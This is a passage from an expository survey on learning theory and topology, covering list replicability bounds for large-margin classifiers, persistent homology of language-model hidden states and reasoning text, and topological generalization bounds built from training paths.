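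If at most two sets overlapped at any point on a globe, every $q(x)$ would be a pole or lie on the great-circle arc between two poles. Finitely many arcs cannot fill the surface, so three sets must meet somewhere. In general, blends of $k$ poles lie in a slice of the sphere of dimension at most $k-1$. If $k$ never exceeded $d$, these finitely many slices would have zero total volume and $q$ could not reach every point, so some $d+1$ sets must meet.

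Suppose a learner for the 100 inputs had a list of only 99 hypotheses and kept to it in 99.5% of runs. On each source, at least one listed hypothesis would appear in more than 1% of runs. For each hypothesis, take the region of sources where its loss is below one half and it appears in more than 1% of runs. These regions would cover the 99-sphere, and some source would lie in 100 of them. The probabilities of those 100 hypotheses on that source would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The same argument shows that the list must have at least $d$ hypotheses for every class of VC dimension $d$, total or partial, at every error below one half.

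For the class of all labellings the bound is exact, so allowing more error does not improve stability until the error reaches one half. Beyond that point, a much shorter list is enough. For example, a learner that may err on 51% of examples can output whichever of "every sign is a stop sign" and "no sign is a stop sign" fits its sample better, which reduces its list from 100 to two.

### Linear classifiers with a margin

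A linear classifier separates inputs by a flat boundary, here through the origin. All inputs are scaled to length 1, and $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, so $|\langle w,x\rangle|$ is the distance from input $x$ to the boundary. With margin $\gamma$, the concept $c_w$ labels $x$ with the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$ if this distance is at least $\gamma$, and leaves $x$ unlabelled otherwise. These concepts form a partial class. The learner may assume that some boundary has an empty band around it, and its predictions inside the band do not count. Support vector machines, a standard method for finding the boundary with the widest margin, work well in high dimensions because of assumptions like this one.

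The perceptron shows why the margin helps. It keeps a vector $v$, initially zero, and predicts the sign of $\langle v,x\rangle$. After a mistake it adds $x$ to $v$ if the correct label was $+1$ and subtracts $x$ otherwise. Each mistake raises $\langle w,v\rangle$ by at least $\gamma$. It raises the squared length of $v$ by at most 1, because $\langle v,x\rangle$ did not have the correct sign. After $M$ mistakes, $\gamma M\leq\langle w,v\rangle\leq\sqrt{M}$, so $M\leq 1/\gamma^2$. At margin 0.5 the perceptron makes at most four mistakes in any dimension, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 4.

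The list, by contrast, grows with the number of dimensions. In 2025, Blondal and colleagues proved that for every margin between 0 and 1 and every error below one half, the shortest list in $d$ dimensions has between $d/2+1$ and $d$ hypotheses. To prove the upper bound, they use a learner that trains support vector machines on many separate batches, averages the resulting directions and rounds the average to the nearest member of a fixed, finely spaced set of directions. If that set is in general position, no point of the sphere is equally close to more than $d$ of its members. With enough batches the average hardly varies, so it rounds to one of at most $d$ directions.

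Blondal and colleagues showed in 2026 that, for margins below $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.707), the shortest list length that works for every permitted error, however small, is exactly the dimension $d$. At margin 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions, that length is 1,000.

The proof assigns to each direction $w$ the source that draws inputs uniformly from outside the band and labels them with $c_w$. For two directions at least 90° apart, some inputs lie outside both bands, on the positive side of one boundary and the negative side of the other. Any hypothesis must mislabel each of these inputs on one of the two sources, so it cannot have small losses on both, where "small" depends on the share of such inputs. Directions whose sources share an accurate hypothesis are therefore less than 90° apart, so each region fits in a hemisphere and the covering theorem applies. For perpendicular directions, such inputs fill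 a positive share of the sphere only if $2\gamma^2<1$, which gives the limit $1/\sqrt2$ on $\gamma$.

In high dimensions that share is tiny. At margin 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions, the argument works only for errors below roughly $10^{-90}$, which is too small for any experiment to check. At an error of 1%, the proven range for the list size is still 501 to 1,000. The answer at practical error levels is clearer for learners that return linear classifiers, such as support vector machines. A linear classifier errs on at least half of the source for any direction 90° or more from its own, so its region always fits in a hemisphere. Blondal and colleagues conclude that such learners need a list of at least $d$ at every margin and every error below one half.

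When the margin is close to 1, all positive examples lie in a small cap around $w$ and all negative ones in the opposite cap, so one labelled example nearly determines $w$. The learner starts from a cover of the sphere in which no set contains two opposite points and the sets overlap as little as possible. It finds the first set in the cover that contains a small ball around its example (or around the opposite point, if the label was negative), and predicts $+1$ inside that set and $-1$ outside. It makes no errors, and its list has $\lceil d/2\rceil+1$ hypotheses, or 501 in 1,000 dimensions. The higher bound does not apply because these hypotheses are not linear and the sets in the cover need not fit in hemispheres. The list still grows without limit as the dimension increases, although an online learner makes at most one mistake at any margin above 0.707.

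### Why the equivalence fails for partial classes

For total classes, a finite Littlestone dimension guarantees a finite list. Large-margin classifiers in all dimensions together form a partial class whose Littlestone dimension is at most $1/\gamma^2$, but no finite list works for it. The class is still privately learnable, and replicable with a shared seed, from a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension of the space. These properties are therefore not equivalent for partial classes, as they are for total ones.

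The tournament proof for total classes relies on the fact that once an online learner has made all its possible mistakes, its hypothesis must be the true function. With a partial class, that hypothesis is right only where the true concept is defined. Two accurate runs can therefore differ inside the band, but list replicability requires them to match there too.

Blondal and colleagues show that filling in the missing labels, which turns the partial class into a total one, never keeps the Littlestone dimension small. At a fixed error, a total class of Littlestone dimension $\ell$ has a list of at most $2^{O(\ell^2)}$ hypotheses, while any total class that extends the large-margin classifiers needs a list of more than $d/2$. So $\ell$ must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log d}$. At margins above 0.707, this gives a partial class that has Littlestone dimension 1 but whose total extensions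 all have infinite Littlestone dimension.

The loss of stability is less serious if the runs can share a seed. Hopkins and Moran's formula implies that about ten shared random bits are enough for two runs in 1,000 dimensions to agree more than half the time.

### Measuring the dimension of a learning problem

The proofs so far use a different sphere for each lower bound and a different algorithm for each upper bound. For classes on finitely many inputs, Blondal and colleagues replace these with a single quantity adapted from a classical definition of dimension.

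The Lebesgue covering dimension of a space is the smallest number $n$ such that every finite open cover can be trimmed until no point lies in more than $n+1$ sets. A line segment has dimension 1 because any such cover can be trimmed until no point lies in more than two sets, and some covers cannot be trimmed further. For a square the limit is three sets, as in a brick wall whose bricks overlap slightly at the joints. Lebesgue's covering theorem implies that a $d$-dimensional cube has dimension at least $d$, because it states that if no set in an open cover of the cube touches two opposite faces, some point lies in at least $d+1$ sets.

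Applied directly to the space of realizable distributions over $n$ inputs, this definition always gives $n-1$, whether the class contains one function or all of them. It distinguishes sources that a learner can treat alike, since all sources on one side of the diamond, or on one face of the octahedron, have the same perfect hypothesis. The simplicial covering dimension therefore considers only covers in which each such face fits inside a single set. As before, we trim each cover to reduce the overlap as far as possible, and the worst cover determines the dimension.

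For every class on finitely many inputs, Blondal and colleagues prove that

$$\text{list replicability number}=\text{simplicial covering dimension}+1.$$

The argument uses, for each hypothesis, the set of sources on which its loss is below $\varepsilon$. This set contains the whole face on which the loss is zero, so these sets form a cover of the permitted kind. Trimming them until at most $L$ overlap at any point amounts to colouring the sources so that at most $L$ colours meet anywhere. For finite classes, such a colouring exists exactly when a learner with a list of size $L$ does. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these covers become as hard to trim as any permitted cover. The 1 is added because a space of dimension $n$ forces $n+1$ sets to meet.

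Blondal and colleagues compute the simplicial covering dimension exactly for extremal classes. A class is extremal if, whenever it can label a set of inputs in every possible way, it can also do so while the labels of all other inputs stay fixed. If an extremal class is missing at least one labelling, its simplicial covering dimension equals its VC dimension $d$, and its shortest list has $d+1$ hypotheses. If it contains every labelling, its shortest list has $d$ hypotheses.

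The extra hypothesis comes from the inputs with fixed labels. Suppose a class can label faded and bright signs in all four ways, but always labels striped signs "stop". Without striped signs, the sources form the outline of a diamond, which can be coloured so that no more than two colours meet at any point. Allowing sources to contain any proportion of striped signs fills in the diamond, and three colours must then meet somewhere.

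Cut-off rules on three or more redness levels are extremal with VC dimension 1, so they again need a list of two. Bands have VC dimension 2 and need a list of three. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have VC dimension 4 on a suitable finite set of points in the plane, where they need a list of five. In $k$ dimensions, boxes have VC dimension up to $2k$ and need a list of up to $2k+1$. These values for boxes were new, and they apply only to finite sets of inputs, because even cut-off rules have no finite list when redness varies continuously.

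### Open questions

In the realizable setting, no class is known to need a longer list at one error below one half than at another, and Blondal and colleagues ask whether any class, total or partial, does. Large-margin classifiers are a natural candidate, since at margin 0.5 their exact list length in high dimensions is proven only for very small errors. Blondal and colleagues also ask which margins and errors give a list of exactly $d$ hypotheses, and whether every length between $\lceil d/2\rceil+1$ and $d$ occurs for some margin and error.

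It is unclear which of the remaining equivalences hold for partial classes. Private learnability implies both a finite Littlestone dimension and replicability with a shared seed, but in 2025 Blondal and colleagues knew of no proof in the other direction. No one had found a combinatorial dimension that determines when a partial class has a finite list, either.

The broadest open question is whether a small VC dimension guarantees a short list for total classes on finitely many inputs. Any such guarantee must allow the list size to grow exponentially with the VC dimension, because the class of 1,024 experts has VC dimension 10 and needs a list of 513. Blondal and colleagues point out that the answer would be yes if every class could be enlarged to an extremal class whose VC dimension is bounded in terms of the original's. Whether this is possible is also a well-known open problem.

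## Persistent homology as a measure of a model's internal states

Persistent homology uses topology to describe data from one model, whereas the covering theorems use it to prove limits on every learning algorithm. When a language model processes a question, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and persistent homology records how these points cluster and whether they surround holes. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a survey, found more work on such internal representations than on network structure, input and output spaces, or training.

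### Clusters and loops

The Vietoris–Rips complex is a shape built from a finite set of points and a distance $\epsilon$. An edge joins any two points that are at most $\epsilon$ apart, a triangle fills the space between any three points that are all joined to one another, a tetrahedron does the same for four, and so on in higher dimensions. The points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices. As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, persistent homology records the distance at which each cluster or loop appears, called its birth, and the distance at which it merges or fills in, called its death.

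The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate clusters until $\epsilon = 1$, when all four sides appear. Three of the clusters then merge into the fourth, and the sides form a loop around an empty middle. At $\epsilon = \sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ the square's diagonals appear, triangles fill the middle and the loop dies. The record contains three clusters that last from 0 to 1, one that never dies, and a loop that lasts from 1 to $\sqrt2$. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. Short-lived features lie close to the diagonal line where birth equals death.

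A program computes this record by adding the simplices one at a time, in order of the distance at which they appear. Each simplex creates or destroys a feature. If the square's corners are $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ in order, the sides $AB$, $BC$ and $CD$ each merge two clusters. The side $DA$ connects two corners of the same cluster, so it creates the loop. To check whether triangles have filled the loop, the program adds up their edges and cancels any edge that occurs twice. The triangles $ABC$ and $ACD$ share the diagonal $AC$, which cancels. The four sides of the square remain, so the two triangles together fill the loop.

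The death distances of the clusters can be found without topology, since they are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. For the square, any three sides form such a tree. The loops add information that these lengths don't contain. Four points in a row, each 1 away from the next, have a tree with the same three edge lengths as the square's but never form a loop.

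### The stability theorem

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that small changes in the data move the diagram only slightly. Their theorem concerns a continuous function $f$ on a space, and follows the region where $f$ is at most $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ grows. For a set of points, $f$ can be the distance to the nearest one. If $D(f)$ and $D(g)$ are the diagrams of two such functions, then

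$$d_B(D(f),D(g)) \leq \max_x |f(x)-g(x)|.$$

The bottleneck distance $d_B$ is defined by pairing each point in either diagram with a point in the other or on the diagonal. Pairing a point with the diagonal amounts to treating it as noise. Each pairing has a largest distance between paired points, and $d_B$ is the smallest such value over all pairings. The theorem requires a space built from finitely many simplices, and functions whose clusters and holes change at only finitely many levels and are finite in number at each level.

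*Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2021) gives a simple explanation of why persistence diagrams are stable for finite complexes. The order in which the simplices appear alone determines which simplex destroys which feature. If the distances change gradually and this order stays the same, each birth and death shifts by no more than the distances do. Two simplices can swap places only at a moment when they appear together, and both orders then give the same diagram, so the diagram never jumps.

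Chazal and colleagues later proved a version for Vietoris–Rips complexes, which Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *TIPS*. If no distance between two points changes by more than $\delta$, the diagram moves by at most $\delta$. For example, if each corner of the square moves by at most 0.05, distances change by at most 0.1, so the loop's birth stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and its death between about 1.31 and 1.51. In a larger set of points, the same movement might create extra loops, but none with a lifetime above 0.2.

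### What the theorem leaves open

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Playing Telephone with AI* presents topological data analysis as robust to noise. This is true if every point moves a little, but adding a single point can change the record completely. For example, a fifth point in the centre of the square is about 0.707 from each corner. When the sides appear at $\epsilon = 1$, each immediately forms a filled triangle with the centre, so the loop never exists. In a study of prompts, the fifth point could be one extra word.

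The choice of distance matters just as much. If we measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate, the diagonals of the square have length 1 and the loop again disappears. If we add up the coordinate differences, the diagonals have length 2 and the loop lives more than twice as long as before. Many studies also reduce the number of dimensions first, which can remove the loop too. For example, projecting the square onto one of its sides leaves the corners in only two places. The theorem applies once someone has chosen a distance and a projection, but it doesn't help with choosing them.

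It also does not show that the diagram means anything about the model. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a hidden unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters the distances between hidden states, and usually the diagram too. Researchers often treat nearby hidden states as similar in meaning. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) cautions that this interpretation needs testing for each model and task.

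### Detecting ill-posed questions

Jiang and colleagues test whether a model's hidden states can be used to detect that a question is ambiguous, underspecified or contradictory before the model answers it. They take the hidden states of the question's tokens at one layer, reduce their dimension, compute the persistence diagram and summarize it in seven numbers. Three describe the clusters: the average death distance, how even the death distances are, and the share of their total that comes from the five largest. Four describe the loops: their total and longest lifetimes relative to the width of the point cloud, how even the lifetimes are, and whether there are any loops. A logistic regression classifier then predicts from these numbers whether the question is ill-posed.

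Jiang and colleagues tried this on eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five random splits of each data set. The first data set, AmbigQA, has equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, with 8,288 for training and 2,370 for testing. The second, CLAMBER, has nine categories, with 2,240 questions for training and 640 for testing. The main baseline was a probe that uses seven individual hidden-state numbers chosen because they predict ambiguity. They also showed the models a few examples and asked them to classify the questions. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the categories, weighting each equally.

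| Average over eight models | Topology | Seven-number probe | Prompting with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, two categories | 78.60% | 75.51% | 54.06% |
| CLAMBER, nine categories | 39.44% | 36.64% | 35.81% |

The results behind these averages vary a lot between models. On AmbigQA, the probe beats topology for three of the eight models, by as much as 5.7 points for Ministral-3-14B. On CLAMBER, some other method beats topology for four of the eight, and asking the model directly works better for both Gemma models.

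More seriously, the classifier may not measure the models at all. On AmbigQA its scores lie between 78.0% and 79.3% for every model, while the probe's range from 66.5% to 83.6%. One would expect such uniform scores if the seven numbers mostly reflected a property of the questions, such as their length. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with a clear version, and clarifying a question usually means adding words. The number of tokens directly affects the summary. If all the tree's edges were equally long, the five longest would make up 56% of the total length for a question of 10 tokens but 36% for one of 15. The comparison includes no classifier based on question length alone or on average distance, so it can't rule out this explanation.

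Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of their numbers, the average death distance and the longest loop lifetime, can separate ill-posed questions from clear ones. But the proof assumes that ambiguity takes the form of widely separated clusters or long-lived loops, and that the hidden states preserve this geometry closely enough. The experiment would need to establish whether real models meet these conditions. They also acknowledge that the stability theorem does not cover all seven numbers. For example, a tiny movement can create a very short loop, which changes the number that records whether any loop exists.

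In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues use the seven numbers to change the model's behaviour. For each new question, they find training questions with similar topology, some that the model handled well and some that it answered too readily. They add the difference between the two groups' average hidden states to the model's hidden states for the new question. In tests on two models, using questions that the unmodified models had handled badly, 55.6% of responses were acceptable on AmbigQA and 46.7% on CLAMBER. A rival method based on the seven-number probe reached 22.3% and 32.6%. However, the rival made the same change for every question and altered only seven hidden-state numbers, while the new method made a different change each time and altered all of them. Choosing the similar questions by an ordinary measure, such as the distance between their average hidden states, would show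 whether topology made the difference. Another proposal, *TopoSteer* (2026), uses topology to select the layer at which to make such changes.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used the method to study how hidden states change during fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model helpful or harmless. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture, training only a small set of added weights. At each checkpoint they gave the model 250 prompts of each of three kinds and recorded the hidden state of the last token at five layers. This produced a cloud of 250 points for each kind of prompt at each layer. They measured how much the loop diagram changed from one checkpoint to the next.

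Most of the movement occurred early in training. In Gemma-3-1B it peaked near step 20 and then declined. To test whether this timing could be due to chance, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints many times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training objective, the movement was significantly more concentrated in the first third of training than in the shuffled versions. The early peak also appeared when they trained each of three models three times with different random seeds.

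Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Malhotra and colleagues compared topology with simple distance statistics on the same points. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points all showed the same early burst. These statistics soon returned to baseline, while the loop measure stayed higher for longer. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the loop measure detects continuing reorganization that the simpler statistics miss.

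That may be right, but noise could have a similar effect. Random points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, with the same number of points and dimensions, produce about 238 loops. The stability theorem limits the bottleneck distance, which is the largest move of any loop, but the Wasserstein distance used here combines the moves of all the loops. If noise moves each of the 238 loops by 0.1, the bottleneck distance is 0.1 but the Wasserstein distance is about 1.5. Moving the points at random by a realistic amount and measuring the resulting Wasserstein distance would show how much of the later signal is noise.

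The random cloud also casts doubt on the clusters. In 2,000 dimensions, two points from a standard normal distribution are typically about 63 apart, give or take 1, so the edges of a minimum spanning tree all have similar lengths. Malhotra and colleagues measure this evenness by an entropy, which is about 5.07 for their random cloud. That is almost the maximum for their 160-point subsamples, and the entropy for fine-tuned models is close to it. Malhotra and colleagues therefore rely on the combined changes in 41 summary numbers rather than on any one of them.

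The evidence that different objectives leave different traces is weaker than the evidence for the early peak. During the early burst, the repeated runs showed no detectable difference between helpful, harmless and mixed training, with $p$-values from 0.92 to 0.998. Differences appeared by the end of training, but at that point each objective had only one run per model. Swapping the labels therefore leaves the test statistic unchanged, so the test can't distinguish an effect of the objective from chance.

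Topology also gave little advance notice of changes in behaviour. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the hidden states changed, but refusals of harmful prompts stayed around 2–3% throughout. A direct comparison of the models' next-word probabilities, which is much simpler to compute than the topology, did show a change. In the runs compared, the topological peak came at most five training steps before the peak in that change, and often at the same checkpoint.

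The computation was manageable because the clouds were small, and it all ran on one Apple workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. A subsample of 160 points has up to 12,720 edges and 669,920 triangles, and Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples from each cloud. For 10,000 points, the number of possible triangles rises to about 167 billion. Good software avoids storing most of them, but large clouds still usually require sampling, which adds noise. Malhotra and colleagues' subsamples also overlap, and they warn that treating them as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance.

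Results from one layer or model family may not carry over to others. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances along a tree, which doesn't require homology. Across ten open-weight models, the final layers were often much more tree-like than the middle ones, and models of similar size from different families differed strongly.

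### The shape of written reasoning

Other studies apply persistent homology to the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee et al., 2025) reports that topological features predict the quality of this reasoning text much better than standard graph measures do. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) compares three ways of prompting a model: to reason in a single chain of steps, to explore a tree of alternatives, or to build a graph whose branches may merge and return to earlier steps. A separate language model turns each written step into a point, so the resulting point cloud represents the text and not the reasoning model's hidden states.

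On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini answered 67.0% correctly with chains, 75.5% with trees and 79.0% with graphs. The average number of loops rose in the same order, from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70. Li and colleagues conclude that richer topology is associated with higher accuracy. But before computing the loops, they shifted the points to reflect the structure of the reasoning, using step order for chains, depth and branch for trees, and the pattern of connections for graphs. These shifts account for part of the differences in loop counts. The association also fails for GPT-3.5-turbo on general-knowledge questions, where graphs produced ten times as many loops as chains but slightly lower accuracy, 52.9% against 54.5%.

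In Li and colleagues' own analysis, the loops predicted accuracy less well than text length or time taken did. When they looked only at the path that led to the final answer, the correlation changed sign, and fewer loops went with higher accuracy. They interpret this as broad exploration followed by a focused conclusion. That is plausible, but an explanation that fits both positive and negative correlations is hard to refute without a prediction made in advance.

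Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, avoid choosing a distance. They treat words as points, leave out very common ones, and join all the remaining words in each sentence, adding the sentences in order. In their example, three sentences of a short proof link "odd" with "square", "square" with "remainder", and "odd" with "remainder". This creates a loop, which the fourth sentence fills by using all three words together. The score is the total lifetime of all the loops divided by the average total for randomly shuffled versions of the same text, so a lower score means a simpler topology.

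With 24 texts of each kind, the median score was 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories. Each of 135 mathematics papers written by OpenAI's systems was also paired with a human paper from the same field, and the human paper had the lower score in 126 pairs. Across 48 open-weight models attempting 30 competition problems, the reasoning of more capable models tended to have simpler topology, with a rank correlation of −0.444. This comparison used only the first 100 sentences of each attempt.

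This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, because a loop among words that share sentences is different from a loop among points that represent whole steps. It does show that more loops do not consistently indicate better or worse reasoning. Kapulkin and Kershaw admit that writing style could explain the difference between human and AI papers, and the same concern applies to the comparison of models. The rank correlation of −0.444 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' ranks. Kapulkin and Kershaw describe the link as a statistical tendency, not a way to judge whether a particular text is correct.

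## Predicting test error from the shape of the training path

Persistent homology can also describe how a network's weights move during training. Each step produces a new weight vector, so a run of 5,000 steps gives 5,000 points in a space with one dimension per weight. Several groups have proposed that the shape of this path predicts the generalization gap. If so, a developer could compare training settings without a test set.

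### Why the path might matter

A network's training loss has many minima, and some generalize better than others. The path that training takes around a minimum depends on the data, the optimizer and its settings, all of which affect the gap between training and test error.

There is also an argument from counting. Suppose someone fixes 5,000 models before seeing any data and then measures each one's loss, which lies between 0 and 1, on 50,000 examples. With 99% probability, every one of the 5,000 gaps is at most

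$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(5{,}000/0.01)}{2\times 50{,}000}} \approx 0.011.$$

The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, and nearly identical models count as one. So if a long path stays close to a few points, its worst gap should be small.

A training path, however, depends on the data. The same formula gives 0.007 for a single model chosen before the data are seen, but the gap may be 50 percentage points for a single network that has memorized its sample. A bound for training paths must therefore also limit how strongly the path depends on the sample.

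### Two dimensions that agree

Covering a line segment with balls half as large takes about twice as many of them, and covering a square takes about four times as many. If the number $N_\delta$ of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover a set $W$ grows like $\delta^{-d}$, then $d$ is the box-counting dimension of $W$:

$$\dim_{\text{box}} W = \limsup_{\delta\to 0}\frac{\log N_\delta(W)}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

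It need not be a whole number. A very jagged path can have a dimension between 1 and 2.

The persistent-homology dimension uses the distances at which clusters merge, which are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. For a finite set of points with such a tree $\mathcal{T}$, the $\alpha$-weighted lifetime sum is

$$E_\alpha = \sum_{e\in\mathcal{T}} |e|^\alpha.$$

The minimum spanning tree of any finite set of points on a segment of length 1 has total length $E_1$ at most 1. In a unit square, $k$ random points lie roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ from their neighbours, so the total length grows like $\sqrt{k}$, but the sum of squared lengths stays bounded. If $E_\alpha$ is the sum of the edge lengths raised to the power $\alpha$, the persistent-homology dimension of a set is the smallest exponent above which $E_\alpha$ stays bounded over all finite subsets. It is 1 for the segment and 2 for the square.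 Kozma, Lotker and Stupp, and later Schweinhart, proved results showing that this dimension equals the upper box dimension for every bounded set.

### The 2021 bound

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used this equality to restate an earlier bound by Şimşekli and colleagues. Let $W$ be the set of all weights on the path. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the weights, then for large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

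$$\sup_{w\in W}\left|L_S(w)-L_D(w)\right| \leq 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim W+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The number of weights does not appear. With 50,000 examples, $B=L=M=1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and a dimension of 1.5, the bound is about 0.15.

The constant $M$ limits how strongly the path can depend on the sample. The theorem assumes that $\Pr[A\cap C]\leq M\Pr[A]\Pr[C]$ for every event $A$ about the training losses and every event $C$ about where the path goes. At $M=1$ the path is independent of the losses, so the network has learned nothing from them. If the losses determine the path, and a certain path has a probability of one in a million, $M$ must be at least a million. That would add little to the bound, because only $\log M$ enters. But if training involves no randomness and the data vary continuously, events about the path can have arbitrarily small probabilities. No finite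 $M$ is then large enough, and the theorem does not apply.

To estimate the dimension, Birdal and colleagues save the last 200 weight vectors of a run (1,000 for AlexNet, an image network), draw random subsets of increasing size $k$ and compute the length $E_1$ of each subset's tree. In a set of dimension $d$, this length grows like $k^{1-1/d}$. The slope $m$ of a plot of $\log E_1$ against $\log k$ therefore gives the estimate $d = 1/(1-m)$. For example, if doubling the number of points makes the tree 1.41 times as long, then $m=0.5$ and $d=2$. On simulated random paths in 128 dimensions, with true dimensions between 1 and 2, the estimates were accurate but slightly too high.

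For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Birdal and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 between the dimension and the gap, at batch sizes (examples per training step) of 64, 100 and 128 respectively. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In a small experiment, adding the estimated dimension to the training loss as a penalty improved test accuracy, mostly at learning rates (step sizes) where training without the penalty had gone badly.

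### Measures for finitely many steps

Real training takes finitely many steps, and any finite set has box-counting dimension 0, because once the balls are small enough to hold one point each, shrinking them further doesn't increase their number. The slope in the estimate therefore describes only a limited range of subset sizes, and the theorem about dimension does not explain why the slope should predict anything.

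Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem by using the length of the tree itself. Their starting point, which *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) also sets out, is a bound on the largest gap along the path by

$$2L\delta + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_\delta}{n}} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},$$

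which holds with probability at least $1-\zeta$. The first term is the cost of treating all models in a ball as one, and the second counts the balls. The third allows for the path's dependence on the data through a quantity $I$, a form of mutual information.

If covering the path takes $N$ balls of radius $\delta$, a tree that connects its points must have a length of at least $(N-1)\delta/4$. A short tree therefore guarantees a small number of balls. With $\delta = B/(L\sqrt{n})$, the first two terms become

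$$\frac{2B}{\sqrt{n}}+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log\left(1+4L\sqrt{n}\,E_1/B\right)}{n}}.$$

For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 with gradients no longer than 1 make a path of length at most 10, so the tree's length is also at most 10. With 50,000 examples and $B=L=1$, these two terms add up to at most 0.047.

Andreeva and colleagues also use magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points in a set. It gives each point $a$ a weight $\beta(a)$ such that

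$$\sum_b e^{-s\,\rho(a,b)}\beta(b) = 1 \quad\text{for every } a,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between points and $s$ sets the scale. The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For two points a distance $r$ apart it equals $2/(1+e^{-sr})$, which rises from 1 when they coincide to almost 2 when they are far apart. Some weights can be negative in larger sets. Positive magnitude leaves these out, and Andreeva and colleagues prove a bound on the gap in terms of its logarithm, with the same information term.

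Both measures work with several kinds of distance. Euclidean distance between weight vectors has the same rescaling problem as distance between hidden states. A loss-based distance, which averages the difference between two models' losses over the training examples, is zero for two networks that differ only by such a rescaling.

### How well the measures rank training runs

Andreeva and colleagues tested three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and CaiT) on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and two graph networks (GraphSage and GatedGCN) on MNIST handwritten digits converted into graphs. They started from weights that already fitted the training data and trained for 5,000 more steps at each combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They computed the gap using the worst test error along the path.

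Their main score is the average of two values of Kendall's coefficient, one computed by varying only the learning rate and the other by varying only the batch size. The table gives this score for measures that use the loss-based distance.

| Network and data | Persistent-homology dimension | Lifetime sum | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
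| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The newer measures clearly outperform the dimension. For both transformers, the dimension fails mainly when the batch size varies. On ViT, its coefficient is 0.93 across learning rates but −0.67 across batch sizes, while the lifetime sum's coefficients are 0.95 and 0.67. Switching to Euclidean distance lowers the lifetime sum's average coefficient on ViT from 0.81 to 0.32.

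But a high coefficient across learning rates is weak evidence for topology. Larger steps spread the points of the path further apart, so almost any measure of the path's size changes with the learning rate. If the gap changes with it too, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. On ViT, nine of the 18 measures compared have the same coefficient across learning rates, 0.95. The simplest explanation is that all nine rank the runs by learning rate, which the developer already knows. The comparison includes only topological measures, so it does not show whether they predict the gap better than the learning rate does.

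### Learning rate as a common cause

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for the persistent-homology dimension. The team trained fully connected networks of five and seven layers (FCN-5 and FCN-7) on MNIST and on California house prices, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They again used six learning rates and six batch sizes, and then ran 5,000 extra steps. The baselines were the length of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table shows Spearman rank correlations with the gap, averaged over ten random seeds except for AlexNet.

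| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Length of weight vector | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-5, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| FCN-7, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| FCN-5, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| FCN-7, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

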